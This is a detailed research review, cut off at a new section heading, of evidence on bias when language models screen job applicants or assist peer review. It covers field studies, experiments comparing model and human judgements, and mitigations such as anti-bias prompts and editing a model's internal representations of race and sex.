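Even if papers from well-known universities are better on average, it can be unfair to judge a paper by that average. Peer review is supposed to apply the same criteria to every paper, and an author at a lesser-known university cannot change the average quality of its papers. Accepted papers also improve a university's reputation, which helps its next papers get accepted. If the review already reflects the institution and the editor considers it too, the institution counts twice.

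The strongest argument for considering reputation is that the text cannot show some things, such as whether the authors ran an experiment as described. A record of reliable work is some evidence that they did, and a record of retractions is evidence against it. But a university's name and an author's publication count are weak evidence of honesty. Asking for the data and code would be a more direct check.

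Heavy hedging in a paper can be a sign that its authors doubt their results, so a reviewer may reasonably look at those results more closely. If the results turn out to be sound, the hedging should no longer affect the score.

### What anonymity removes

Deleting the author's name and institution removes the cues that caused the prestige effects in these experiments, but it does not always hide the author from a model. Before Howell and colleagues disguised their ten *PNAS* papers, GPT-4o-mini correctly identified who had written six of them. It had no internet access, and the journal had published the papers after the model's training data ended, but the model had learned the titles and authors from earlier preprints and news coverage. After the researchers altered the titles and abstracts, it could no longer identify anyone.

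A journal can't ask every author to do that, since it reviews the title and abstract too. The problem also favours prominent authors, because their work is more likely to attract attention before publication. A model that can search the web might find the preprint of almost any paper.

A filename or document properties may still include the author's name, and Popov suggests scrambling such information before a model sees the file. Removing names does not change a paper's wording, which can also affect the review. All the papers in *Style Over Substance?* were anonymous, and the cautiously worded versions still lost.

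## Do these biases reach real decisions?

No employer or conference acts on the model's answers in a laboratory audit. Evidence from systems in use is much thinner. For hiring, it consists mainly of small tests of two commercial platforms and a very large study of a vendor whose software did not use language models. The evidence for peer review is better, and includes a randomised experiment in which a looser policy on language models left scores and acceptances almost unchanged.

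### Tests of two recruitment platforms

In January and February 2026, the British charity Privacy International tested two platforms that score applicants for employers. Manatal manages applications and can add information from candidates' public social media profiles. Talenteria automates parts of recruitment and, according to its website, uses OpenAI's ChatGPT for initial screening. Privacy International's *Humanless Resources?*, published in July, describes the results.

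The charity posted ten identical advertisements for a technologist and applied to each with the same CV. It then sent ten identical applications to a single advertisement, and repeated both tests for a legal officer's job. Both platforms gave identical CVs different scores. On Talenteria, the differences were large enough to determine whether an applicant was interviewed or rejected.

Privacy International also had ChatGPT write a CV using the language of the job advertisement. Unlike the human-written CV, it named no employers or universities, yet both platforms tended to score AI-written CVs higher.

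These tests were very small, with ten applications in each and only two jobs. Ten identical applications can show that scores vary, but give only a rough idea of how often the variation would change a decision. The comparison between AI and human writing is weaker still, because sending the same CV ten times adds no new examples of either. The ChatGPT version also repeated the advertisement's wording, which was the strongest influence on scores in Pagan and colleagues' test of cover letters, so a person who copied the same phrases might have gained as much.

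As in a laboratory audit, no employer acted on the scores. The products may also have changed since then, and Manatal describes its AI features as a beta version.

### Four million applications through one vendor

By far the largest of these studies concerns pymetrics, a vendor whose assessments were not language models. Applicants played 12 or 16 online games designed to measure traits such as processing speed and willingness to take risks. For each client, pymetrics trained a model to distinguish the game results of at least 50 current employees in the role from those of random people in its database. The model then marked each applicant "recommend" or "do not recommend".

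Bommasani and colleagues analysed 4,197,168 applications to 1,746 positions at 156 employers from December 2018 to December 2022. The study shows two problems that any widely shared screening system could have. It cannot show how a language model responds to a name or a confident tone, because the models evaluated game results rather than résumés.

The first concerns how auditors add up results. A common American test divides each group's selection rate by the highest group's rate and flags a ratio below 0.8 if the difference is also statistically significant. Across all positions, pymetrics recommended 58.3% of white applicants, 56.8% of Hispanic applicants, 53.3% of Asian applicants and 52.5% of Black applicants. The ratio for Black applicants was 0.90, which passes the test.

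Bommasani and colleagues also tested each position separately. After they corrected for the number of tests, 10.6% of positions failed for Black applicants, and those positions received 25.9% of all applications from Black applicants. For Asian applicants, 5.3% of positions failed, and those received 14.7% of all applications from Asian applicants.

Stanford HAI's *AI Hiring Tools Can Yield Racial Bias and Systemic Rejection* (2026), the researchers' own summary, gives the example of a tool that often recommends Black applicants for warehouse jobs but rarely for finance jobs. The invented numbers below show how these two patterns can cancel out.

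| Job | White applicants recommended | Black applicants recommended | Lower rate divided by higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warehouse | 50 of 100 | 62 of 100 | 0.81 |
| Finance | 60 of 100 | 42 of 100 | 0.70 |
| Both | 110 of 200 | 104 of 200 | 0.95 |

The total looks almost equal, but the finance job fails the test. The warehouse's higher rate doesn't help a Black applicant for the finance job. The total can mislead even if the model doesn't favour Black applicants for any job, because they may apply more often for jobs where it recommends nearly everyone.

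If pymetrics had recommended Black applicants in the failing positions as often as the most successful group, it would have recommended 11,513 more of their 39,986 applications, or about 29 more in every 100. For Asian applicants, the figure was about 25 in every 100.

Selection rates alone cannot show why the groups fared differently, and Bommasani and colleagues had no measure of how well the games predicted job performance. Only about 40% of applicants stated their race, and the researchers had to leave out positions with too few such applicants. They therefore expect that they undercounted the affected positions and applicants. The gaps appeared even though the games contained no obvious information about race and pymetrics tried to remove bias from every model.

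### How one system can reject the same person everywhere

The second problem arises when many employers depend on one vendor. An applicant's game results remained valid for 330 days, and pymetrics reused most of them for later applications. In 42 cases, different companies used the same model. Someone who applied to two companies that shared a model would receive the same score from both.

Most people who applied more than once were screened by different models, but these still used many of the same game results. Of the people who applied for four positions, 10% were recommended for none, as were 4% of those who applied for ten. If each position had independently rejected half of its applicants, more than the actual average of 41.8%, those figures would have been about 6% and 0.1%.

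Some of these people may have been weak applicants whom separate screeners would also have rejected. To address this, Bommasani and colleagues looked at an experiment in which Kline, Rose and Walters (2022) sent 83,000 invented applications to 108 large American companies. Rejections in that experiment were spread about as evenly as they would be if the decisions were independent.

Kline and colleagues designed their applications to be about equally appealing, which removed most of the differences in quality that might lead several employers to reject the same person. Real applicants differ more. The pymetrics data therefore show that rejections were concentrated on certain people, but the comparison can't establish how much of this came from employers sharing a vendor.

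Bommasani and colleagues also asked pymetrics to score a random sample of applicants with 495 of its models. All 939 applicants with usable results received a recommendation from at least 52 models, so no one was unsuitable for every job. Nobody applies for every job, though, and when the researchers limited each person to models that similar applicants had encountered, it took 25 applications to bring the chance of being rejected every time below 0.1%, compared with ten if the decisions had been independent.

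Language models could produce the same pattern if many employers used one model with similar instructions. An applicant whose writing style the model scored low would be at a disadvantage with all of them. Random variation of the kind Privacy International found would weaken the pattern, because a CV that failed at one employer could pass at another. Making a model's scores more consistent would remove some arbitrary decisions, but it could also lead more employers to reject the same people.

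### When a person has the last word

A biased recommendation does less harm if a recruiter corrects it. *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025) cites a 2024 survey by Resume Builder in which only 21% of companies rejected applicants without human review. The paper's experiment tested whether people correct biased recommendations.

The 528 participants were U.S. adults recruited online. In each of up to four rounds, they had four minutes to read five résumés and choose three people to interview. Two candidates were white and two were Black, Asian or Hispanic, depending on the participant's group. Names and memberships indicated race, and all four had about equally good work histories. The fifth candidate was plainly unqualified. Anyone who avoided the fifth therefore had to pick two people from one racial group and one from the other.

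Participants had no AI advice in the first round. In the others, they saw recommendations that they believed came from an AI system but that the researchers had set in advance. Some recommendations were neutral, some always favoured one group, and some favoured one group more moderately, at rates based on tests of embedding models rather than chat models. The jobs were either high-status, such as construction manager, or low-status, such as housekeeper.

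The table shows the estimated probability that a participant picked both white candidates and only one of the others.

| AI recommendations | High-status jobs | Low-status jobs |
|---|---|---|
| None | 49% | 41% |
| Neutral | 49% | 54% |
| Moderately favoured white candidates | 75% | 70% |
| Always favoured white candidates | 90% | 85% |
| Moderately favoured the other group | 25% | 23% |
| Always favoured the other group | 9% | 14% |

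Participants showed no significant racial preference without advice or with neutral advice. When the advice was moderately biased, their choices closely matched the AI's rates, with no significant difference. When the advice was completely one-sided, they resisted it only a little.

The advice sometimes influenced even participants who called it unimportant. In that group, completely one-sided advice changed choices by about 49 percentage points when it contradicted racial stereotypes about status, but by only 4 points when it matched those stereotypes. Hiring experience made no significant difference. These comparisons were exploratory, so they are less certain than the main result.

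The four suitable candidates were about equally good, so participants lost nothing by following the AI. They may have used it only to break ties, and a recruiter who sees a clear difference in qualifications might overrule it. But participants were not always attentive, and in 15% of rounds they chose the unqualified candidate, whom the AI never recommended. Wilson and colleagues excluded those rounds, so the table describes the more careful decisions.

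Brookings' *AI's threat to individual autonomy in hiring decisions*, a commentary by members of the team, argues that requiring a human in the loop is not enough. The experiment supports this for close decisions made quickly. Evidence from real workplaces is mixed. Bommasani and colleagues cite research in which following an algorithm's recommendations led to better hires. They also cite research in which people guided by an algorithm discriminated more than people deciding alone.

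### AI-assisted reviews at ICLR 2024

In peer review, the model usually advises a human reviewer, whose score then counts towards the decision. In *The AI Review Lottery*, Russo Latona, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2024) measured how common this was at ICLR 2024, about a year after ChatGPT appeared. They ran all 28,028 reviews through GPTZero, a program that estimates whether a model wrote a text. They then subtracted GPTZero's typical false-alarm rate on reviews from before ChatGPT, and estimated that at least 15.8% of the ICLR 2024 reviews were AI-assisted.

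The researchers then compared AI-assisted and human reviews of the same paper. The AI-assisted reviews gave scores 0.14 points higher on average, on a scale from 1 to 10. When the two scores differed, the AI-assisted one was higher 53.4% of the time.

To estimate how AI-assisted reviews affect acceptance decisions, researchers matched each paper that had exactly one such review with a paper that had none. The two papers had the same number of reviews and, apart from one review in each, the same scores. Papers with the AI-assisted review were 3.1 percentage points more likely to be accepted. Among borderline papers, the difference was 4.9 points.

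The estimate of 3.1 points is imprecise. Its p-value of 0.024 implies a 95% confidence interval from about 0.4 to 5.8 points. The estimate also looks large for such a small change in scores. Papers had 3.8 reviews on average, so raising one review's score by 0.14 points raises a paper's mean score by less than 0.04. Longer or more fluent reviews may have helped persuade the area chairs, who recommend decisions, or the matched papers may have differed in some way the researchers could not see.

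Reviewers also chose whether to use a model. Those who did may already have been more lenient or more hurried, in which case they would have given higher scores without it. GPTZero can't distinguish a reviewer who asked a model to correct grammar from one who let it judge the paper. The result is evidence that AI-assisted reviews were slightly more generous in 2024, but weaker evidence that the models caused this.

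### The experiment at ICML 2026

A randomised experiment avoids the problem of reviewers choosing for themselves. ICML 2026 had two policies. One banned reviewers from using language models at all. The other let them use the models to understand a paper and polish their own text, but not to judge the paper or draft the review.

Dudík and colleagues took the 16,877 papers whose authors accepted either policy and randomly moved 10% of them to the ban.

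| Outcome | Ban | Limited use allowed |
|---|---|---|
| Papers | 1,686 | 15,191 |
| Accepted | 27.0% | 26.5% |
| Mean score, from 1 to 6 | 3.31 | 3.32 |
| Mean reviewer confidence, from 1 to 5 | 3.57 | 3.55 |
| Mean review length, in characters | 3,383 | 3,633 |

Neither scores nor acceptances changed significantly. Reviews were about 7% longer under the looser policy, and area chairs rated them slightly better. Adjusting for length removed about half of that difference in ratings.

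Papers under the looser policy could still have some reviewers who were under the ban, which would weaken any effect. A second comparison avoided this problem by using 1,920 reviewers randomly assigned to one policy or the other. On the 940 papers with reviewers from both groups, average scores were 0.002 points higher under the looser policy, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.067 to 0.071.

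The experiment randomly assigned reviewers to a policy, not to using or avoiding a model, and many broke the rules. In the anonymous survey, 91.5% of reviewers under the looser policy said they had used a model, compared with 22.5% of those under the ban. Results from Pangram, another program for detecting AI text, suggested a much smaller difference. It classed 48.2% of reviews from reviewers assigned to the ban as fully human-written, compared with 35.4% from the other group.

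If the policy affected scores only by changing how many reviewers used a model, the effect of using one can be estimated as

effect of use = effect of the policy ÷ change in the share of reviews that used a model.

The confidence interval for the effect of use runs from about −0.10 to 0.10 points based on the survey's 69-percentage-point difference in use, and from about −0.52 to 0.55 points based on Pangram's 12.8-point difference. The true difference is uncertain because Pangram may miss reviewers who used a model only to understand the paper, while the survey relied on volunteers to answer honestly and was not limited to the randomised reviewers.

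The ICLR estimate of 0.14 points on a ten-point scale corresponds to about 0.08 points on ICML's scale, which lies within both ranges, so the two studies are compatible. The ICML result shows that allowing limited use of models did not noticeably inflate scores, but it does not rule out a slight effect on each review.

It also provides little evidence about reviews in which a model does the judging, because both policies forbade that. Even so, 14.8% of reviewers under the looser policy said in the survey that they had used a model to identify a paper's strengths or weaknesses. One respondent admitted that they may have been "influenced by the LLM to change the final judgment."

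An unchanged acceptance rate also doesn't show that the same papers got in. If models led reviewers to favour confidently worded papers over cautious ones, some papers would replace others while the average score stayed the same. Dudík and colleagues did not test for this.

### Which effects still lack field evidence

No field study has yet shown whether the order of résumés, the wording of the instructions or an applicant's name changes who gets an interview when a language model screens real applicants. Some laboratory tests found a large preference for AI-written applications, but the only evidence of it in commercial products comes from Privacy International's small tests. The effects of prestige and cautious prose on AI-assisted peer review decisions are also untested in the field. Sharma and colleagues did look for favouritism towards AI-assisted papers in real conference reviews, and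 they found little.

The main obstacle to answering this question for hiring is access to data. Researchers who send invented applications to employers see only the final response, and those who audit a model in a laboratory don't see what employers do with its answers. Pymetrics shared its records voluntarily, and Bommasani and colleagues worry that their findings may discourage other vendors from doing the same.

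A useful record would contain the exact text sent to the model, including the order of the applicants, along with the model's version, its answer and the employer's decision. An auditor could then repeat the request with the names or order swapped, much as Bommasani and colleagues reran the pymetrics models, and see which real recommendations would have changed. This works only while that version of the model is available.

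Employers could measure the order effect more directly by shuffling applicants at random and comparing interview rates by place in the list. If 12% of applicants in the top half of the lists got interviews and 10% of those in the bottom half did, an employer would need about 3,800 applicants in each half to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The average pymetrics position attracted 2,404 applications, so a few positions of that size would be enough.

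An employer could measure how much recruiters follow the model's score by hiding it for a random share of applicants. To find out whether the model picks better employees, the employer would also have to hire some applicants the model scored low, because it can't otherwise see how they perform.

A conference could supply a model's review for a random half of its papers and compare decisions between the two halves. Where reviewers can see the authors' names, the conference could also hide those names from the model for some papers. That would show whether prestige affects the model's review and whether that effect changes which papers are accepted.

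## Are the models fairer or more accurate than the people they would replace?

Recent models find planted errors in papers far more often than human reviewers do, and most models tested on matched applications have shown smaller racial gaps than American employers. Neither result shows whether models or people make better decisions overall. The largest experiment with real job applicants used AI to interview people, not to select them. In peer review, human scores have predicted acceptance better than AI scores.

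### How people respond to names, fame and order

Kline and colleagues' experiment with 83,000 invented applications provides the best human baseline for racial discrimination. A distinctively Black name lowered an applicant's chance of hearing from an employer by 2.1 percentage points. In the audit by Gao and colleagues, GPT-3.5 Turbo favoured white applicants by almost the same margin, but most later models had smaller gaps, usually in favour of Black applicants. The comparison is rough because contacting an applicant takes up an employer's time, which a model's "yes" does not.

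Employers also differ from one another. The 20% of companies with the largest racial gaps accounted for nearly half of the contacts that Black applicants lost. On average, the companies did not significantly favour either sex, but some favoured men and others favoured women. An applicant at a disadvantage with one company could therefore do better at another, but this would be less likely if all the companies used the same model.

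Human reviewers strongly favor famous authors. In 2016, Kanu Okike and colleagues sent one mock manuscript to 119 reviewers for an orthopaedics journal. Half were told that the authors were two past presidents of the American Academy of Orthopaedic Surgeons, and the rest saw no names, according to Henry's *Study: Peer Reviewers Swayed by Prestige*. Of the reviewers who saw the names, 87% recommended acceptance, compared with 68% of the others. In *Nobel and Novice* (2022), Huber, Inoua and colleagues asked researchers to review a finance paper written jointly by a Nobel laureate and a little-known colleague. When reviewers saw only the laureate's name, 23% recommended rejection, compared with 48% when they saw no name and 65% when they saw only the colleague's.

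Each of these experiments used a single paper and very famous people. The gap in ordinary double-blind review is much smaller. *Bias at the Borderline* (Ibrahim, Rahwan and Zaki, 2026) examined 10,416 ICLR papers with scores near the acceptance threshold. At the same scores, papers without an author from a top-25 computer-science institution were 0.5 to 1.6 percentage points less likely to be accepted. The gap was 3.4 points for papers already posted as preprints, which can reveal who wrote them, and 0.2 points for the rest.

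Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Who Pays for Open Review?*, come closest to a like-for-like comparison of how prestige affects human and model ratings. Across more than 18,000 ICLR 2026 submissions, human ratings rose more steeply with the authors' institutional standing when a preprint had appeared before the review. From the lowest-standing institutions to the highest, the extra rise was 0.06 to 0.19 points on a scale from 0 to 10. The researchers then had five models rate 600 of the submissions with different descriptions of the author. Four of the five gave ratings 0.2 to 0.6 points higher when the author was described as a well-known researcher with over 100,000 citations rather than "a less established researcher".

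The models therefore look more biased than the people, but they also received a stronger cue. The prompt stated the author's reputation, whereas many human reviewers probably never looked for the preprint. Authors also choose whether to post a preprint, so the two groups of papers may differ in other ways.

Order affects people too. In *Interview Sequences and the Formation of Subjective Assessments*, Radbruch and Schiprowski found that interviewers rated candidates lower when the previous candidate had been strong. Feenberg and colleagues (2017) studied a weekly email that lists new economics papers in random order, and found that the first paper was about 30% more likely to be viewed, downloaded and cited. Their study measured what busy people read, not which of two papers they judge to be better.

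The tasks are too different to compare these human effects with the models' preference for the first or second résumé. A proper test would give recruiters and a model the same pairs of résumés in both orders. It would need different recruiters for each order, because a person remembers the first comparison.

### Disagreement and workload

In 2021, two human committees at the NeurIPS conference reviewed the same sample of papers and disagreed on 23% of the decisions. Beygelzimer and colleagues (2023) estimated that rerunning the whole review process would have replaced about half of the accepted papers. Claude Sonnet 4.6's verdict differed between native and non-native wording on 16% of papers, which is not unusually inconsistent by that standard.

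Reviewers and recruiters also have too much to read. *How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?* (2026) reports that reviewing the submissions to ICLR 2026 took 18,054 reviewers and 76,139 reviews. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (2026) reports that the AI system at AAAI-26 reviewed all 22,977 papers in less than a day. In hiring, Castleman and colleagues mention firms that screen hundreds of thousands of résumés for a single post. No recruiter will read all of those with care, so the realistic alternative to a language model may be a keyword filter or a few seconds' glance, and a model can improve on either even if it is worse than an attentive recruiter.

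### Can models recognise the better applicant?

The table shows how all nine models did in Castleman and colleagues' tests on pairs of unequal applicants and pairs of equal ones. A range gives the results for résumés written by two different models.

| Model | Chose the better applicant, one qualification apart | Three apart | Declined to choose between equal software engineers | Between equal nurse practitioners |
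|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 87–93% | 99% | 95% | 94% |
| GPT-5 | 83–90% | 98–99% | 98% | 84% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 82–88% | 98% | 99% | 98% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 74–82% | 96–99% | 37% | 61% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 73–84% | 95–99% | 75% | 54% |
| DeepSeek 3.1 | 66–73% | 91–95% | 90% | 93% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 64–67% | 73–81% | 18% | 23% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 50–59% | 86–97% | 72% | 46% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 44–50% | 76–88% | 96% | 99% |

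A model has to do well on both equal and unequal pairs. One that always declined to choose would score 100% on the equal pairs and zero on the unequal ones, and Llama 3.3 70B leaned toward declining. Llama 3.1 8B instead picked one applicant in most equal pairs. When it failed on an unequal pair, it picked the weaker applicant 65% of the time, whereas most models usually declined. That error can lose the stronger applicant the job, while declining only leaves the employer's staff with some extra work.

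When an award or membership indicated race and sex, the models wrongly preferred white men in 14% of pairs of equal candidates, and the other groups in an average of 24%. When the models had to choose, most still selected white men least often, but GPT-5 chose the groups about equally.

Castleman and colleagues did not give the test to recruiters. In the closest human comparison, which used Roy and colleagues' similar pairs, about 80% of experts' judgements agreed with the intended ranking. GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4 did better than that on Castleman and colleagues' hardest pairs, but the two studies used different résumés, and the order of the résumés strongly affected the models that Roy and colleagues tested. An expert may also have a good reason to disagree with the intended ranking, because such tests treat every qualification as equally important.

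### AI interviewers in the field

*Voice AI in Firms* (Jabarian and Henkel, 2025) reports an experiment with 70,884 applications for customer-service jobs in the Philippines. A recruitment firm randomly assigned applicants to a human interviewer, an AI voice agent or a choice between the two. The voice agent used a language model and followed the same interview guide as the recruiters. Human recruiters made every hiring decision after reviewing the applicant's interview and standardised test.

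Applicants received a job offer 9.73% of the time after an AI interview and 8.70% of the time after a human one, a relative increase of 12%. The share of all applicants who were still employed after a month rose by 17%. Among applicants who accepted an offer, those interviewed by AI were 6% more likely to be employed a month later. This suggests that the extra offers didn't come from lower standards, which should have led the extra employees to leave sooner. The 2026 version of *Voice AI in Firms* adds that hired workers were no less productive.

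Jabarian and Henkel attribute the improvement mainly to consistency. The AI interviews covered more topics on average, and their transcripts contained more of the features that predicted offers after human interviews. Fewer applicants reported discrimination based on sex after AI interviews (3.30%) than after human ones (5.98%). The firm's recruiters had expected the AI to do worse.

The AI interviews also had drawbacks. About 5% of applicants ended the interview because they did not want to talk to an AI, and 7% of interviews had technical problems. Recruiters needed about twice as long to review AI interviews, according to eWeek's *AI-interviewed Applicants are 12% More Likely to Get an Offer*.

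The experiment is strong evidence that AI can collect useful information from applicants for entry-level jobs. It provides little evidence on whether a model can judge that information, because people did the judging. Jabarian and Henkel also cite Awuah and colleagues (2025), who found that adding AI to the screening stage made hiring more successful. That study is closer to using models on résumés, but it concerns AI added to a hiring process rather than a model deciding alone.

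### Are AI reviews better than human reviews?

Models have their clearest advantage over people in finding methodological errors. A team led by Ruslan Rust tested 15 models on clinical papers with known errors, as Gomenyuk (2026) reported in *Большие языковые модели лучше людей обнаружили методологические ошибки в клинических исследованиях*. The models' average detection rates ranged from 53% to 99%, with Claude Opus 5.5 highest, whereas the 607 human reviewers in an earlier study found about 27% of the errors. Because the models might have memorised those papers, the team also planted the same 14 types of error in trials published in 2026.

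King and Worthington compared 134 whole human reviews of 124 manuscripts with reviews of the same manuscripts by Claude Opus 4.8. The human reviews came from a Harvard service that pays experts to help authors improve their drafts. GPT-5.5 judged each pair in both orders, and a review won only if GPT-5.5 preferred it both times. The AI reviews won 87% to 100% of pairs, depending on the aspect judged, and contained incorrect claims about a third as often as the human ones. When GPT-5.5 also received the manuscript, it preferred the AI review in at least 132 of the 134 pairs, according to Dolan (2026), in *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons*.

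An AI judge may favor AI reviews for their style. To check for this, King and Worthington rewrote the human reviews in the AI's style and asked three former journal editors to judge ten of the pairs. The editors also preferred most of the AI reviews. Heng Li (2026), in *Is AI review better than human review?*, objects that the editors could not assess a review's scientific depth because they had not read the papers as closely as an author or a dedicated reviewer would.

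Authors, who know their papers best, have given mixed verdicts on AI reviews. Li cites Lemberger and colleagues (2026), in which authors rated human reviews of their papers higher on everything except clarity and politeness. At AAAI-26, authors preferred the AI reviews on more criteria than they preferred the human ones, but complained of the AI's verbosity, nitpicking and weak judgement about the big picture. They did not have to answer each of the AI's points, as authors usually must in a journal review. Authors may also favour reviews that require less work from them.

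King and Worthington's human reviewers had instructions to help the author, not to decide whether the paper deserved publication. Turner (2026), in *AI Reviews Might Beat Human Peer Reviews*, argues that publication decisions still need an accountable editor and trusted human reviewers. A list of accurate criticisms helps an author revise a paper even if it does not show which criticisms are serious enough for rejection.

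Models' scores are less impressive than their comments. In *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026), human reviewers gave ICLR papers an average of 4.3, while a GPT model gave 6.8 and Llama and Qwen models gave 7.9. A generous reviewer can still rank papers well, so how well the scores predict acceptance is a better test. *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* (2026) measured how often a randomly chosen accepted paper had a higher average score than a rejected one, counting ties as half.

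| ICLR 2026 papers | Human scores | AI scores | All scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one review of each kind (8,015 papers) | 82.2% | 71.0% | 88.4% |
| At least two of each kind (1,850 papers) | 79.8% | 75.1% | 87.9% |

This test favours the human scores if area chairs relied on them more when making decisions. It also measures agreement with an inconsistent process. Better calibration may close the gap. According to *How Well Do LLMs Perform in Peer Review?*, a Stanford system adjusted to ICLR 2025 reviews matched a human reviewer's scores about as closely as a second human reviewer would.

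### What counts as merit?

The studies disagree partly because they define a good decision differently. Castleman and colleagues count listed qualifications, Jabarian and Henkel look at job offers and whether hires were still employed after a month, and the ICLR comparison uses other people's decisions as the standard. A model could do well by one of these standards and badly by another. Résumés are also unreliable. *Better Together* (2025) cites research in which 60% of job seekers admitted to claiming skills they lacked, so a model can read a résumé correctly and still choose the weaker worker.

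The later success of papers also doesn't show whether area chairs were biased towards prestigious authors. Ibrahim and colleagues followed borderline papers using citations, two measures of novelty, a measure of disruption and, for rejected papers, the journal or conference that eventually published them. If area chairs had held less prestigious authors to a higher standard, those authors' papers should have done better afterwards. Ibrahim and colleagues found no reliable sign of this in 27 tests. However, prestige may attract citations by itself, which would hide a real bias. Area chairs may also have used prestige as an accurate guide to quality. That could make their decisions more accurate but would still defeat the purpose of anonymous review, so the more accurate decision may not be the fairer one.

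### One model's errors, repeated

Replacing a panel of human reviewers with copies of one model can make the panel worse, even if the model is more accurate than each person. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists assessed reviews of papers from Nature-family journals. Two human reviewers made the same criticism of the same part of a paper 3.4% of the time, compared with 20.9% for two AI reviewers. Because different people notice different problems, their mistakes partly cancel when an editor combines their reviews, while copies of one model are more likely to miss the same thing.

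Suppose each reviewer's score misses a paper's true quality by a random error with standard deviation *s*, and the errors of any two reviewers have correlation *r*. The average of *n* scores then has an error of

*s* × √((1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)/*n*).

In an invented example, human reviewers have a typical error of *s* = 1, and the correlation between their errors is *r* = 0.2. A model is more accurate, with *s* = 0.8, but its errors are more alike from run to run, with *r* = 0.8. Each run of the model is more accurate than each person, but the average of three runs has a typical error of 0.74, compared with 0.68 for the average of three people. If the model's errors also have a correlation of 0.2 with the people's, the average of two people and one model run does best, with a typical error of 0.64.

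The formula covers only random errors. If the model always marks down cautious prose by half a point, it will do so in all three runs. Human reviewers can also lose their independence. *Designing AI-Augmented Peer Review* warns that two reviewers who read the same AI assessment may make the same mistakes.

The evidence from real papers supports mixed panels of human and AI reviewers more strongly than replacing all the human reviewers. Human and AI scores together predicted ICLR decisions better than either did alone, although some of that gain comes from having more reviews. In the study of Nature-family papers, 81.8% of the points that only AI reviewers raised were correct. Replacing one human reviewer with one AI reviewer left the panel's range of criticisms almost unchanged, but three AI reviewers made only about half of the specific criticisms that a human panel did.

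## Which safeguards reduce the biases?

Removing a cue from the text is more reliable than asking a model to ignore it. Instructions to be fair have had little consistent effect, even on recent models. Deleting names prevents a model from reacting to them, but other details in a résumé can still reveal the applicant's race or sex. Engineers can also suppress a model's internal representation of race and sex, which has worked well in tests but requires access to the model's internals.

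### Telling the model to be fair

Adding an anti-bias instruction to a prompt takes almost no effort and can be done with any model, and early tests suggested that it could nearly eliminate bias. Karvonen and Marks found that it did not do so with more realistic prompts (*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, 2025). They gave models about 110 real résumés from IT workers, with names and pronouns that indicated a Black or white man or woman, and asked whether to interview each candidate. Every prompt contained one of four anti-bias instructions, which ranged from a brief reminder of discrimination law to several paragraphs on fairness.

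When Karvonen and Marks used short prompts, interview rates hardly differed between groups. They then added the employer's name, the job's location and a description of the company's culture from its careers page. With Meta's details, GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 invited Black candidates 7 to 9 percentage points more often than white ones. The gap reached 12 points in Mistral Small, an open model. The models also invited women more often than men, though the gap was usually smaller. Deleting the passages about diversity from Meta's description left the gaps about the same size.

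Asking three commercial models to reason briefly before answering reduced the racial gap to between 0 and 4 points. Adding an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates raised the gap to between 5 and 8 points.

Every prompt contained an anti-bias instruction, so the experiment does not show whether the instructions narrowed the gaps. The added detail also made the models stricter. Mistral Small accepted 87% of candidates with the short prompts and 40% with the long ones. The short prompts led to so few rejections that they may have hidden an existing preference.

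A newer test gave a similar result. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* tested five models, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, on 60 résumés in a standard Japanese format. Women scored 0.16 points higher than men on a ten-point scale. When the prompt told the models to disregard the candidate's name and sex completely, women still scored 0.14 points higher. The study tried only one wording of the instruction, and the reduction was not statistically significant. The confidence interval suggests that the instruction removed at most about two fifths of the gap.

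Instructions to ignore writing style have also failed. In *Implicit Grading Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), the prompt told two models not to penalise grammar, informal language or style when marking students' work, and both still did.

### Editing the model's internal state

Karvonen and Marks' own remedy changes the lists of numbers that represent each token inside the model. It has four steps:

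1. Run the model on short invented texts about people from two groups, such as Black and white people. In each layer, average the lists for each group.
2. Subtract one average from the other, and divide each number by its usual spread so that a few large numbers don't dominate. Scaled to a length of 1, the result is a direction, **u**, along which the model's representations of the two groups differ.
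3. Find where each group's average lies along **u**, and take the midpoint, *b*.
4. When the model reads a résumé, move every token's list, **v**, to that midpoint:

**v**′ = **v** − (**v**·**u** − *b*)**u**.

Here **v**·**u** is the token's position along **u**. If one group averages 4 and the other 2, the midpoint is 3, and a token at 3.8 moves to 3. Only the position along **u** changes. Karvonen and Marks did this for race and sex in every layer. They chose the midpoint because setting the position to zero left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers.

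The table shows the results for the four open models. The first three columns of figures give Black candidates' lead over white candidates in percentage points, calculated from the study's data and averaged over the four instructions. The last column gives the change in accuracy on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge.

| Model | Short prompt | With Meta's details | After the edit | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
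| Mistral Small 24B | 1.9 | 11.6 | −0.6 | −0.1 |
| Gemma-3 12B | −0.7 | 10.3 | 0.2 | −3.7 |
| Gemma-3 27B | 0.5 | 3.8 | 0.5 | −1.1 |
| Gemma-2 27B | 0.5 | 2.1 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

The edit also reduced the bias when a college suggested the candidate's race. Mistral Small favoured members of alumni groups from Howard and Morehouse, two historically Black institutions, over those from Georgetown and Emory by 7.6 points. After the edit, it favoured the Georgetown and Emory candidates by 1.0 point. The directions came from texts that signalled race in other ways, which suggests that the model represents race similarly whatever the cue.

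Some gaps remained that these averages don't show. With the instruction to check for hidden assumptions, Gemma-3 12B's preference for women grew from 3.6 points to 5.4 after the edit. The edit also changed how strict the models were. Before it, Gemma-3 12B invited 48% of white candidates and 59% of Black candidates. Afterwards, it invited 67% of both. Removing a racial preference does not explain why both rates rose above 59%. Karvonen and Marks did not test whether the edited models still recognised the stronger candidate, and MMLU is a poor substitute for that.

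An edit can also change a model's behaviour without removing the information behind it. *Principled Nonlinear Concept Erasure and Steering* (2026) tested a simpler technique on the old model Llama-2-7B, adding a direction instead of moving to a midpoint. The model then favoured words for the other sex in 92.6% of cases. But a separate program could identify the original sex from the model's internal state 99.3% of the time, up from 78.1% before the edit.

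### Deleting names and other cues

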